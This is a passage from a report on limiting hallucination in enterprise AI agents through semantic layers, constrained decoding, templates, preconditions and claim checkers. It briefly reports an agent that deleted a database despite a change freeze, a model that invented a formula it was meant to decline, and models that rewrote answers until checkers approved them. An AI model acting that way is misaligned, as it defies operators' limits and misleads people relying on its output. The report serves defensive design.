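| GPT-5.3 Codex, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
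| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three tables added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, three tables added | 84.1% | 100% |

On the original tables, the layer could not answer three of the 11 questions because they required too many joins. GPT-5.3 Codex answered those three correctly every time by writing SQL directly. On the other eight, both 2026 models scored 100% with the layer. A language model then created three tables that joined some of the originals in advance, which helped both methods. Ganz and Perigaud note that when the layer fails, it usually returns an error message, while direct SQL returns a plausible but wrong number. For the Halden agent, the error is much safer, provided the model doesn't answer from memory instead.

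A document in the model's input helps less than a program, but it takes little work to write. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work at Cube, another seller of semantic layers, asked three models 100 questions about a retailer's 25 tables. Without the document, the models got 45.5% to 50.5% right. One common mistake was to add up daily stock counts over every day in the data, which gave totals about a thousand times too high. With a document of definitions about 2,200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the models got 67.7% to 68.7% right.

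Pillai's experiment tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 questions about simulated car dealerships, with four levels of help. Each user was allowed to see only certain dealers.

| What the model received | Right values | Broke access rules |
|---|---|---|
| All table descriptions | 0% | 78% |
| Table descriptions found by search | 0% | 53% |
| Agreed definitions | 50% | 35% |
| Definitions, approved joins, access rules, and automatic checks with retries | 95.1% | 0% |

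The zeros in the first two rows are less dramatic than they look, because the right answers depended on rules that the questions didn't mention, such as leaving out inactive dealers. The last row also makes the system look better than it is, because the system checked its queries with the same program that scored them. But only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query triggered a retry, so retries can explain at most 11 points of the 45-point gain over definitions alone. Most of the rest probably came from telling the model about joins and access rules at the start.

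Pillai repeated the test on real vehicle-safety data with 40 questions and answers written by hand. Definitions alone raised accuracy only from 65% to 68%, while the full system scored 100% at first and 97% in a later rerun. A firm that writes down its measures but not its joins and access rules may therefore gain little.

Other high scores are harder to interpret. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a well-known set of 547 database questions, against 23% to 31% for earlier agents without a semantic layer. The earlier agents used older models and lacked the knowledge about each database that the layer contained. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) also cites an error rate of 62.8% in the benchmark's annotations. Unless someone has since corrected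 those errors, a score of 94% may partly reflect agreement with wrong answers.

### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent can check a query's result and try again if it finds a problem. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that browses a catalogue of tables, fetches the descriptions it needs and returns for more if a query fails. Before a query runs, another model checks its joins. It would reject a join on "status", for example, because that would pair every open ticket with every other open record. The agent answered 91.7% of 900 questions about the data of DevRev, a software company, while the next-best system answered 37.1%. Several of the researchers work at DevRev and designed the agent for this kind of data, so other firms shouldn't expect the same margin.

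Repeated search works very well on the web. Steel's public leaderboard lists a top score of 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An agent can often recognise the right web page because it fits all the clues in the question, but it has no similar way to confirm a total from a company database.

Ma and colleagues tested agents on 104 questions whose answers were spread over at least two databases. They damaged the data in ways that six companies had described. For example, one book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another. The agent had to reconcile identifiers like these in 73% of the questions. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, was right 57% of the time, even though an answer counted as right if it contained the correct value alongside wrong ones. Hex wrote in August 2026 that newer attempts were scoring around 85%.

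Among the wrong answers, 57% came from carrying out a good plan badly, 31% from a bad plan and only 11% from choosing the wrong data. In one case, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". Warnings about the damaged data helped on some questions and hurt on others. One agent abandoned a correct answer because of a warning about identifiers that didn't apply to that question. A firm can avoid much of this by keeping a table that matches identifiers across its systems, so the agent doesn't have to work out the matches each time.

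*The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tests newer models on 201 questions that employees of the database company ClickHouse had asked its internal agent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 76.6%. The models' queries almost always ran, and for most models the main cause of failure was a wrong plan. Stronger models found the right tables more reliably. On questions about customer accounts, models in the top half used the necessary tables 87% to 98% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used them 55% of the time.

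These scores may be too high or too low because nobody checked the answer key by hand. Three models answered each question, and any answer that at least two of them gave became the official one. Questions on which all three disagreed, which were probably among the hardest, were dropped.

In a test by Hex, which sells analytics software, agents scored 75% on questions that required gathering evidence but 54% on trap questions, where an obvious answer was wrong. Hex says human analysts often stop when a number looks odd, but models rarely do unless prompted.

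### Wrong answers from the right material

Retrieval by itself does not prevent hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford-led study, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched legal sources before answering. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. Sellers of such tools had claimed that retrieval solved the problem, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The study's figures describe products from 2024 and shouldn't be applied to today's.

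More recent evidence comes from company databases. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,066 questions from the logs of business users. Most depended on internal rules, such as how the company calculates a particular kind of profit. The researchers tested eight systems with the question alone, with a long document containing the rules, and with a short extract of the relevant rules chosen by experts. They also gave 212 of the questions to human experts.

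| What the system or person received | Best AI system, all questions | Same system, sample | Human experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and table descriptions | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| With the long document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| With the short extract | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The best system was Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It still failed on almost four in five questions when given the extract, which contained the relevant rules. Human experts with the same extract were right 84% of the time, so most of the questions were answerable. Once the AI system had the rules, its main difficulty was turning them into a correct query, which better retrieval would not fix.

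Models sometimes also invent the rules for calculating a measure. Pillai asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the "year-over-year change" in complaints, a measure that the semantic layer didn't define. The system was supposed to decline such requests, but the model made up a formula in all three runs.

A firm can find out whether its agent has a retrieval problem by taking questions the agent got wrong, pasting the correct entry into the input by hand and asking again. If the agent now writes $40 for Halden's price, the search needs work. If it still writes $55, a missing entry didn't cause the error, and the firm has to restrict what the model can do with the entry.

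## Limiting what the agent can say and do to what the record contains

A firm can make invented prices less likely by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, or make them impossible by using software that never lets the model type a price. The table lists seven methods, from loosest to strictest. Most firms would combine several.

| Method | What it prevents | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
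|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the supplied data | Nothing for certain | A sentence in the input | The model doesn't follow it |
| Output in a fixed schema | Missing fields and wrong types | Weaker models may reason worse | $55 is as valid as $40 |
| Identifiers chosen from a list | Codes that don't exist | Keeping the list current | The wrong item on the list |
| Constrained decoding | Any name outside a permitted set, however large | Control over how the model picks each token | The wrong permitted name |
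| Templates that a program fills in | Values that differ from the record | Writing every template | The wrong company or field |
| Stored answers returned word for word | New wording of any kind | Writing and reviewing every answer | The answer to a different question |
| Preconditions for actions | Actions that fail a test against the database | Writing rules for every action | A permitted action that is still a mistake |

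### Instructions and definitions

An instruction such as "use only the competitor entry, and write 'not in the record' for anything it lacks" is worth adding because it takes almost no effort. However, it only makes some continuations less probable, without ruling any out. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction barely reduced invented tools.

A firm can also give the model definitions to work from. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested this with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a field and how they relate. Theirs covered an industry's terms, measures and regulations, how people in each job role make decisions, and the handovers between roles. They wrote 50 tasks for five industries, two of them Vietnamese, and ran each task three times under four conditions on three models, for 1,800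 runs. The table shows average scores for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Industry | Nothing added | Eight paragraphs of plain text | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The ontology raised scores by 0.29 and 0.28 in the Vietnamese industries and by an average of 0.12 in the others. All the tasks were in English, so the gap probably reflects the model's limited knowledge of Vietnamese regulation. Tuan and Sanyal conclude that grounding helps most where training data covers a subject least. That fits the theory of one-off facts and suggests that an entry on Halden would help more than one on a famous competitor.

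The study gives much weaker support for ontologies in particular, because plain text did about as well. Some scores also fell, including the average on a question about payment-card security, which dropped from 1.00 to 0.42. The researchers suggest that the added material displaced the model's existing knowledge, but the score was 0.89 in the fourth condition, where the model received the same ontology and a second model only rated its answers. With three runs per condition, much of the drop could be chance.

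Tuan developed the commercial platform that the study tested, including its ontologies. The answer key came from those same ontologies, so the test partly measured whether a model repeats what it has just read. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded all the answers. The finding about Vietnamese industries is plausible, but it needs a test with an independent answer key. The platform controls what the model receives but not what it writes, and Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that a model with perfect context can still break the rules in its answer.

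### Forms and lists

An output schema lists the fields a model must fill in and the type of value each one takes, usually in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. The schema for a competitor comparison might require a company identifier, a price as a number and a certificate status. Other software can then read the result without interpreting prose. The schema would reject "about forty dollars" but accept an incorrect price of $55, because it checks only that the price is a number. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

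A badly designed schema can make the model invent facts. If the price field accepts only a number and the record has no price, the model has to make one up to fill the field. Every field therefore needs to accept a value that means "not in the record".

A developer can also limit a field to a list of values, such as the identifiers that the last search returned. This rules out made-up identifiers, but the list has to contain the right answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about Microsoft's credit rating and can choose only AAA, AA+ or AA. If a developer reused that list for a company rated BBB, the model could only give a rating that was too high.

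### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

A program can enforce a list of allowed names by rejecting any name that isn't on it and asking the model to try again. Constrained decoding instead prevents the model from writing such a name. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Before the software picks one, another program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) calls this program a completion engine.

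For names, the program can find the forbidden tokens with a prefix tree, in which names that begin the same way share a branch. Suppose the record contains three companies and each word is one token.

```
start
 ├─ Halden
 │    ├─ Systems   (end)
 │    └─ Software  (end)
 └─ Norvik
      └─ Data      (end)
```

The model is about to name the company that the salesperson asked about, which is Halden Systems. The probabilities below are made up.

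| Step | The model's probabilities | What the tree permits | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Halden 60%, Hadley 25%, Norvik 5%, others 10% | Halden, Norvik | Halden 92%, Norvik 8% |
| After "Halden" | Group 50%, Systems 30%, Software 10%, others 10% | Systems, Software | Systems 75%, Software 25% |

The tree allows nothing after "Systems" except the end of the name. It raises the probability that the model writes "Halden Systems" from 18% (0.6 × 0.3) to 69%.

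Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the constraint changes the right answer's probability from P to P/Z, where Z is the product of the shares of probability that the constraint keeps at each step on the way to that answer. In this example, Z is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, and 0.18/0.26 is 0.69. Because Z is never more than 1, the constraint can't make the right answer less likely, as long as the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the tree contains the right answer. If the tree doesn't contain it, its probability is zero.

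Rescaling at every step distorts the choice between permitted names. Suppose "Data" follows "Norvik" 90% of the time. The model's original probabilities for the three full names are then 18%, 6% and 4.5%, so in proportion to these, Norvik Data would be chosen about 16% of the time. It is chosen only 8% of the time, because the software chooses the first word without taking into account that half of the model's probability after "Halden" goes to "Group", which isn't permitted. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of decoding myopic.

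The best-known use of the method for entity names is GENRE, which De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*. A year earlier, *An end-to-end Generative Retrieval Method for Sponsored Search Engine* (2019) had used a prefix tree to restrict a model to a closed list of advertising keywords. GENRE reads a passage in which one name is marked, then writes the title of the matching Wikipedia article. Its tree of about six million titles takes up roughly 600 megabytes. To reduce the distortion, GENRE keeps several partial titles at once and ranks them by the model's original probabilities.

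GENRE's average F1 score over six test sets was 79.6 out of 100 without constraints, 85.1 with the tree of all titles and 88.8 with a short list of candidates for each name. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A constrained GENRE can produce only real titles, so its remaining wrong answers were real titles of the wrong articles.

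A firm that runs an open model can add a prefix tree itself. Checking a very large tree can slow the model down, so *FlashTrie* (2026) runs the checks on the same graphics chips as the model. A firm that rents a model is limited to what the provider supports, which is often only JSON. For a few dozen competitors, a JSON schema that lists the permitted names restricts the model to those names just as a prefix tree would.

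### A real name can still be the wrong one

Suppose the salesperson asks about Hadley Group, which is not in the record. The model gives "Hadley" a probability of 97%, "Halden" 2% and "Norvik" 1%. The tree removes "Hadley", and rescaling raises "Halden" from 2% to 67%. The agent then reports on a Halden company, and nothing in the output shows that the model originally gave that name a probability of only 2%.

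One remedy is to add "none of these" to the tree as a fourth branch. This works only if the model gives that branch some probability, and a model that is about to write "Hadley" may give it almost none, so the instructions have to include the option too. Lee and colleagues excluded from their experiments the case where the decoder enforced a format that wasn't in the prompt, because the output was incoherent. If the firm can see the model's probabilities, it can also log how much probability the tree removed at each step. In the Hadley case, the tree removed 97% at the first token, which is a good reason for the software to stop and ask the salesperson.

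In programming, too, a model restricted to real features can still give a wrong answer. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) used constrained decoding to stop models from inventing features of code libraries. In one case, an unconstrained model used the parameter "use_line_collection", which didn't exist. With the constraint, it used only real parameters but still got the answer wrong. The constraint reduced invented features on one benchmark and had mixed results on two others.

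### Permitted relationships

Restricting an agent to names in the record doesn't stop it from inventing relationships between them. *GenIE* (2021), which extracts facts from text, uses one prefix tree for entities and another for relations. Under that scheme, a model could still write "Halden Systems, owned by, Norvik Data" when Norvik doesn't own Halden, because both companies exist and "owned by" is a permitted relation.

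To prevent this, the tree has to contain whole facts. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) collect every path of up to two links that starts from an entity in the question in a knowledge graph. They write each path as a sentence and put all the sentences in a prefix tree. A small model trained for the task then writes ten paths, using only those in the tree, and a larger model reads them and gives the final answer. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) similarly requires each stated fact to exist in the graph, but lets the model write freely between facts.

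With the constraint in place, the reasoning path behind every correct answer in Luo and colleagues' tests existed in the graph. When they removed the constraint on the harder of two question sets, the system got about as many questions right, but only 48.1% of the paths behind its correct answers existed in the graph. Asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, the unconstrained system correctly answered Mobile, Alabama, but its reasoning path wrongly gave his birthplace as Tampa.

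Real paths did not guarantee right answers. On the easier question set, the system gave at least one correct answer for 92.6% of questions, but about a fifth of all its answers were wrong. Some paths were real but irrelevant, and nothing constrained the larger model's final answer. The small model's training also mattered. Without that training, Llama 3.1 8B under the same constraint led to a correct answer for only 28% of questions, about half as many as it answered correctly from memory.

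The graph may also be missing links. If it doesn't record who owns Halden, the tree has no ownership path, and the model has to choose some other path unless the tree includes one that reads "owner not recorded". *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) deals with graphs that are accurate but incomplete. Its method removes only the candidate answers that violate a condition in the question, and scores the rest by how well the graph supports them. That suits a search for possible owners, but a comparison sent to a customer should include only owners that the record confirms.

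### The effect of strict formats on reasoning

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when required to reason in a format such as JSON. The company dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair. Later experiments have largely resolved the disagreement by separating the effects of format instructions in the prompt from those of constraints enforced during decoding.

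Lee and colleagues tested ten models with four formats. In the six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with the decoder lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models, all recent, lost no accuracy when asked for a format. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding on eleven open models. The largest gains came from constraints based on a known fact about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

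*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much larger losses on 100 hard mathematics problems. The prompts asked for JSON, but no decoder enforced it.

| Model | Reasoning in free text | Reasoning inside JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

The result for Haiku seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. The results probably differ because Fan's form was long, with separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach and steps, and Haiku often reached its length limit before it finished. Haiku would probably have lost much less with a short form and a generous limit. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled its length limit.

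Letting the model reason first and fill in the form afterwards recovered most of the loss in both studies. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku from 54.3% to 82.0%. The order matters for agents because every tool call is a form. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a tool call, the model skipped the written reasoning and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. An agent can copy Halden's price without reasoning, but it has to reason about which edition to compare, so it should be allowed to write out its reasoning before each call.

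### Templates that a program fills in

With a template, the model outputs only the template's name and an identifier, such as "price comparison, C-1042". A program then reads the price from the record and inserts it into a sentence that a person wrote in advance, so the output can contain a price of $55 only if the record does.

A looser version lets the model write the prose with placeholders for values, such as "[C-1042, list price]". The program fills in the values and rejects any digit the model typed itself. The text reads more naturally, but the words around a value can still be false. For example, "Halden has just cut its price to $40" could give the correct price even if Halden never cut it.

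Fixed sentences avoid that problem but take more work. Somebody has to write one for each kind of fact and another for when that fact is missing. Otherwise, the program may print "Security certificate: None". Calculations also need code, for example to multiply the price by the number of seats.

The model can still pick the wrong identifier. If it outputs C-1043 by mistake, the program will insert the $70 that Halden Software charges. The template should therefore print the company's full name, the product and the edition from the same entry as the price, so that the salesperson can see the mistake.

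### Stored answers and similar questions

For common questions, a firm can have people write the whole answer in advance. AWS described such a system, a verified semantic cache, in February 2025. HKU SPACE's *Reducing hallucinations in LLM agents with a verified semantic cache* reproduces the post in full. The cache holds pairs of questions and checked answers. When a new question arrives, software compares its embedding with those of the stored questions and takes one of three routes:

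- Above 80% similarity, it returns the stored answer word for word, without using the language model.
- Between 60% and 80%, it gives the stored answer to the model as an example.
- Below 60%, the model answers as usual.

The post's examples show the risk in the first route. In one, the stored question is when AWS's re:Invent conference takes place in 2024. A user asks when it is happening "this year", the match scores 85%, and the software returns the dates for December 2024. AWS published the post in 2025, so by then those dates were for the wrong year. In another example, a user asks for "some new features" and receives a stored answer about only one, with a match score of 92%.

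A similarity score measures how alike two questions are, but very similar questions can have different answers. Suppose the stored question is "What does Halden Systems charge per seat?" and the stored answer is $40. The scores below are made up.

| New question | Similarity | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does Halden Software charge per seat? | 94% | $70 |
| What did Halden Systems charge per seat in 2025? | 92% | $38 |
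| How much is Halden Systems for each user? | 83% | $40 |

Only the third question should receive the stored answer, but it has the lowest score, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the other two. A threshold of 80% accepts all three questions, and a threshold of 95% rejects them all.

In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed thresholds guarantee nothing about correctness and can produce unexpected error rates. Their cache learns from experience when a match is safe and keeps errors below a rate the user sets. That is an improvement, but a 1% limit still allows one wrong answer in a hundred. For prices, it is safer to store each answer under the company's identifier, the field and the date, and to return it only if all three match. The software then has to work out which company and date the question means, but a high similarity score can no longer cause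 it to return another company's price.

The third route is also a problem. When the agent in the post was asked about a new feature of Amazon Bedrock, a service for using AI models, it found no matching stored question and wrongly described Bedrock as a service that provides computing capacity. The firm could have its software return "no approved answer" when no stored question matches. It should also not confuse this design with an ordinary semantic cache, such as the one in AWS's *Solution architecture* for ElastiCache, which reuses answers to earlier questions to save time and money. If the agent once wrote $55, such a cache could keep returning that figure.

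### Preconditions for actions

A precondition is a test that must succeed before software carries out an action. Databases have long worked this way, for instance by refusing an order from a customer who doesn't exist. Before the Halden agent's tool changes a competitor's list price, the software might require that:

- the identifier exists and belongs to the company named in the request
- a saved copy of the source contains the new price
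- the current price is still the one the agent read
- the analyst who owns the field has approved the change.

The $55 fails the second test because no source contains it. The third test is for when the analyst updates the price while the agent is working, which leaves the agent's proposal based on an old value. The software has to run the tests and save the change as a single operation, or the data could change between the two steps.

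The Replit case shows the difference between a precondition and an instruction. Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes was an instruction, and the agent deleted the database anyway. If the database itself had rejected all changes during the freeze, the agent's command would have returned an error. Tuan and Sanyal's platform has a similar safeguard, which holds sensitive operations until a person approves them. Their experiment scored only answers to questions, so it provides no evidence of how well the safeguard works.

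Preconditions can test only what the database contains. A rule that emails may go only to a customer's listed contacts would stop the agent from sending the comparison to another company, but the agent could still choose the wrong contact at the right company. The ban on editing names and identifiers should extend to every other field that a precondition reads, so that the agent can't pass a test by changing the data. The rules must also cover every way of getting the same result, since a strict test on the price tool achieves little if the agent can run its own database commands.

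### The Halden comparison under a template

With these limits in place, the salesperson's request from the opening case produces a different page. The model chooses the template and the identifier C-1042, and a program generates the page.

| Template | Printed page |
|---|---|
| Competitor: {legal name} | Competitor: Halden Systems |
| List price: {price} per {unit}, {edition} ({source}, {date recorded}) | List price: $40 per seat, standard edition (Halden's price list, 15 January 2026) |
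| Owner: {owner, or "not in the record"} | Owner: not in the record |
| Security certificate: {yes, no, or "not in the record"} | Security certificate: not in the record |

The three false statements can no longer appear unless someone has entered them in the record. The model types no numbers, so it can't write $55. It has no place to mention a takeover, because the owner line accepts only a recorded owner. "No" can appear on the certificate line only if a person has entered it with a source. The agent also can't save an invented price to the customer database, because the change would fail its preconditions. The page can still be about the wrong Halden, and the price on it will be wrong if Halden has raised its price since January.

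The page is also much less useful to a salesperson than a good comparison. It has no place to note that Halden's standard edition excludes support, which the firm's own price includes, or to suggest which product would suit this customer. It also has no line for a customer's report that Halden once quoted $32. The firm could add lines for the most common points, but it can't predict everything that will matter in a particular meeting.

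As a compromise, the firm could let the model add a short comment below the template, labeled as AI-written. Software could reject any comment that contains a digit or another company's name, but it would still allow "a larger rival has just bought them", so the firm would also need a way to check the claims in each comment.

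## Checking claims before they go out, and declining to answer

Templates can't cover everything a salesperson needs to write, so the firm will eventually let the model write prose. Suppose the agent drafts this email to a customer: "Halden Systems has raised its list price from $38 to $55 per seat. It has no security certificate, and a larger rival bought it last year. Our product would suit your team better." Before the email goes out, a claim checker can compare each statement with the record. The firm also has to decide what happens to statements that fail and which questions the agent should decline.

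### From a draft to single claims

A language model first splits the draft into claims that can each be true or false separately. Software then attaches the matching entry from the record to each claim, and the checker decides whether the entry supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

| Claim | Entry in the record | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's list price used to be $38 | $38 in 2025 | Supported | Pass |
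| Its list price is now $55 | $40 | Contradicted | Repair, using the value from the field |
| It has no security certificate | Unknown | Neither | Remove |
| A larger rival bought it last year | Owner not recorded | Neither | Remove, and escalate to the owner of the field |
| Our product would suit this team better | None | Opinion | Leave to the salesperson |

The certificate and takeover claims fail in the same way, but a real takeover would matter a great deal to the customer, so that claim is worth a person's time to look up.

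Splitting a text into claims matters because a single score for the whole text can hide one error among many correct statements, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out. The first sentence of the email correctly says that the price was $38 and went up, but it gives the wrong new price. After a repair, the new sentence needs another check. "Raised from $38 to $40" is true, but if the record had listed $35, correcting only the number would have left the sentence saying "raised" when the price had fallen.

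Models split text into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. Only one misstated its text, but another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. For example, a checker given only "It has no security certificate" can't tell which company "it" is.

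Having the model rewrite each claim in full solves this, but the model may correct an error as it rewrites. The checker would then approve a price of $40 while the email still contains $55. The system in "Decomposed Entailment" avoids this by copying claims word for word. A firm can keep the copied words and store the company's identifier next to them. The splitter also has to preserve links between facts. "Halden raised its price because a rival bought it" contains three claims, and the splitter can easily drop the one about the cause.

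Experimental results differ on how much splitting a claim into parts helps. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence, and can otherwise make results worse. A record organised by company and field meets that condition more easily than a folder of documents.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

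Suppose the agent writes "Halden charges $40 per seat and has no security certificate" and cites Halden's price list. The list is real and supports the price, but it doesn't mention certificates. *Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing reports with sources, scores citations claim by claim so that it doesn't give credit for partial support like this. Many citations in the KPMG report had this fault or a worse one.

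Ordinary code can check that a source exists and that a quoted passage appears in the version the agent read. A person or a model has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, and the passage must also be about the right company, edition and period. Some claims have no citation of their own because the writer put one at the end of the paragraph. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written reports, links those claims to their sources before checking them. It also has the model point to where the evidence is in the source, so a human reviewer has much less to read.

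A retrieved document can closely match a claim without supporting it. The method in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim by how closely the retrieved documents match both the claim and the question, then removes claims that score below a cut-off calibrated on labelled examples. This takes little compute, but "Halden charges $55" and "Halden charges $40" would probably get nearly the same score because they are about the same thing.

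Letting the model check its claims from memory is also a mistake. "Wyvern" describes an earlier method, Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its own main claims and answers them from what it learned in training. If it were used to check Halden's price, this method would compare one guess with another.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Good for | What it misses | Cost |
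|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | Prices, dates, identifiers | Anything without a field, and false words around a right value | Almost nothing |
| Entailment model | A sentence against a short passage | Conditions and exceptions, and facts spread over several passages | One run of a small model per claim |
| General model as judge | Claims that need interpretation | Errors in plausible reasoning | One or more calls to a large model |
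| Logic and a solver | Rules with many conditions | Anything the rules don't define | Several model calls, plus hours of preparation |

An entailment model decides whether one text implies another. MiniCheck is a family of these models trained for fact-checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) combined a 7-billion-parameter version with a model trained to split claims into parts, and passed a claim only if all its parts passed. The combination reached 71.4% balanced accuracy over six tests. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing earns 50%. Small entailment models are therefore useful for sorting claims but too weak to be the only check on an email to a customer.

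The most useful comparison comes from Amazon, which sells a logic-based checker called Automated Reasoning checks. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues ran it and its rivals three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies. About two thirds of the answers were right. The researchers made most of the wrong ones by altering right answers, for example by removing a condition.

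| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Three model judges, all must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 21.1% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 84.4% | 17.0% |

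No checker did well at both blocking wrong answers and approving right ones. MiniCheck let through more than a third of the wrong answers, though these questions depended on conditions and exceptions, which are harder to check than a sentence about who owns Halden. Of the five checkers in the table, Amazon's system approved the fewest wrong answers, but it held back 85% of the right ones. LINC, another logic-based system in the test, approved only one wrong answer but just 6.6% of the right ones.

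AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". The system's accuracy in this test, in the usual sense, was 42.4%. The figure above 99% in An and colleagues' results is the system's 99.4% for what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The last column is more informative for someone about to send an approved answer. On that measure, the single Claude judge was only slightly worse than Amazon's system, and it approved almost four times as many right answers. The judge is probably the better choice for most sales emails, but a bank that can send every doubtful answer to a person may reasonably prefer Amazon's system.

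### Translating rules into logic

In Amazon's system, a language model first turns a policy document into variables and formal rules. To check an answer, three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations agree.

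An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half of the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. Visitors pay a 10% tax on what they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and a chatbot says no.

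Without credits, the senior pays $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much. With credits, the fee is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The senior covers $15 with credits that cost $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both rated the chatbot's wrong answer as valid, while the solver found a case in which the senior could get in.

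The bereavement fare that Air Canada's chatbot got wrong suits this treatment because it depends on a few conditions that somebody can write down. Checking Halden's price takes only an exact comparison, and no rule can determine whether a rival bought the company.

A valid verdict covers only what the rules define. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which could pass if no variable captures whether the note is fake. The feature only reports its findings, so the firm's own software has to block the message. AWS charges for every request, whatever the result, and An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds.

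The translation into rules can also be wrong. In a test with Ryanair's refund policy, the first version of the rules banned refunds for all passengers who didn't travel, omitting the exception for those the airline had denied boarding. The solver therefore rejected a correct answer. After several hours of manual corrections to the rules, the solver approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and no wrong ones, down from two. The test had only 62 cases, and the people making the corrections had already seen some of them.

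*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) looks for such errors automatically by translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, at least one translation is faulty. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from two Texas legal codes and found that the hard part was identifying the faulty step.

Checkers can also return their objections to the model so that it rewrites the answer. In a test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that Amazon's system approved from 9% to 46%. But a model that rewrites until a checker approves may end up with an error that the checker can't detect. An and colleagues let models rewrite up to ten times, and their test included 14 questions whose answers were not in the source document. Three of the model-based checkers eventually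 approved answers to all 14, while Amazon's approved an answer to one. A firm should therefore cap rewrites at one or two and then send the claim to a person.

### What reviewers will see

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

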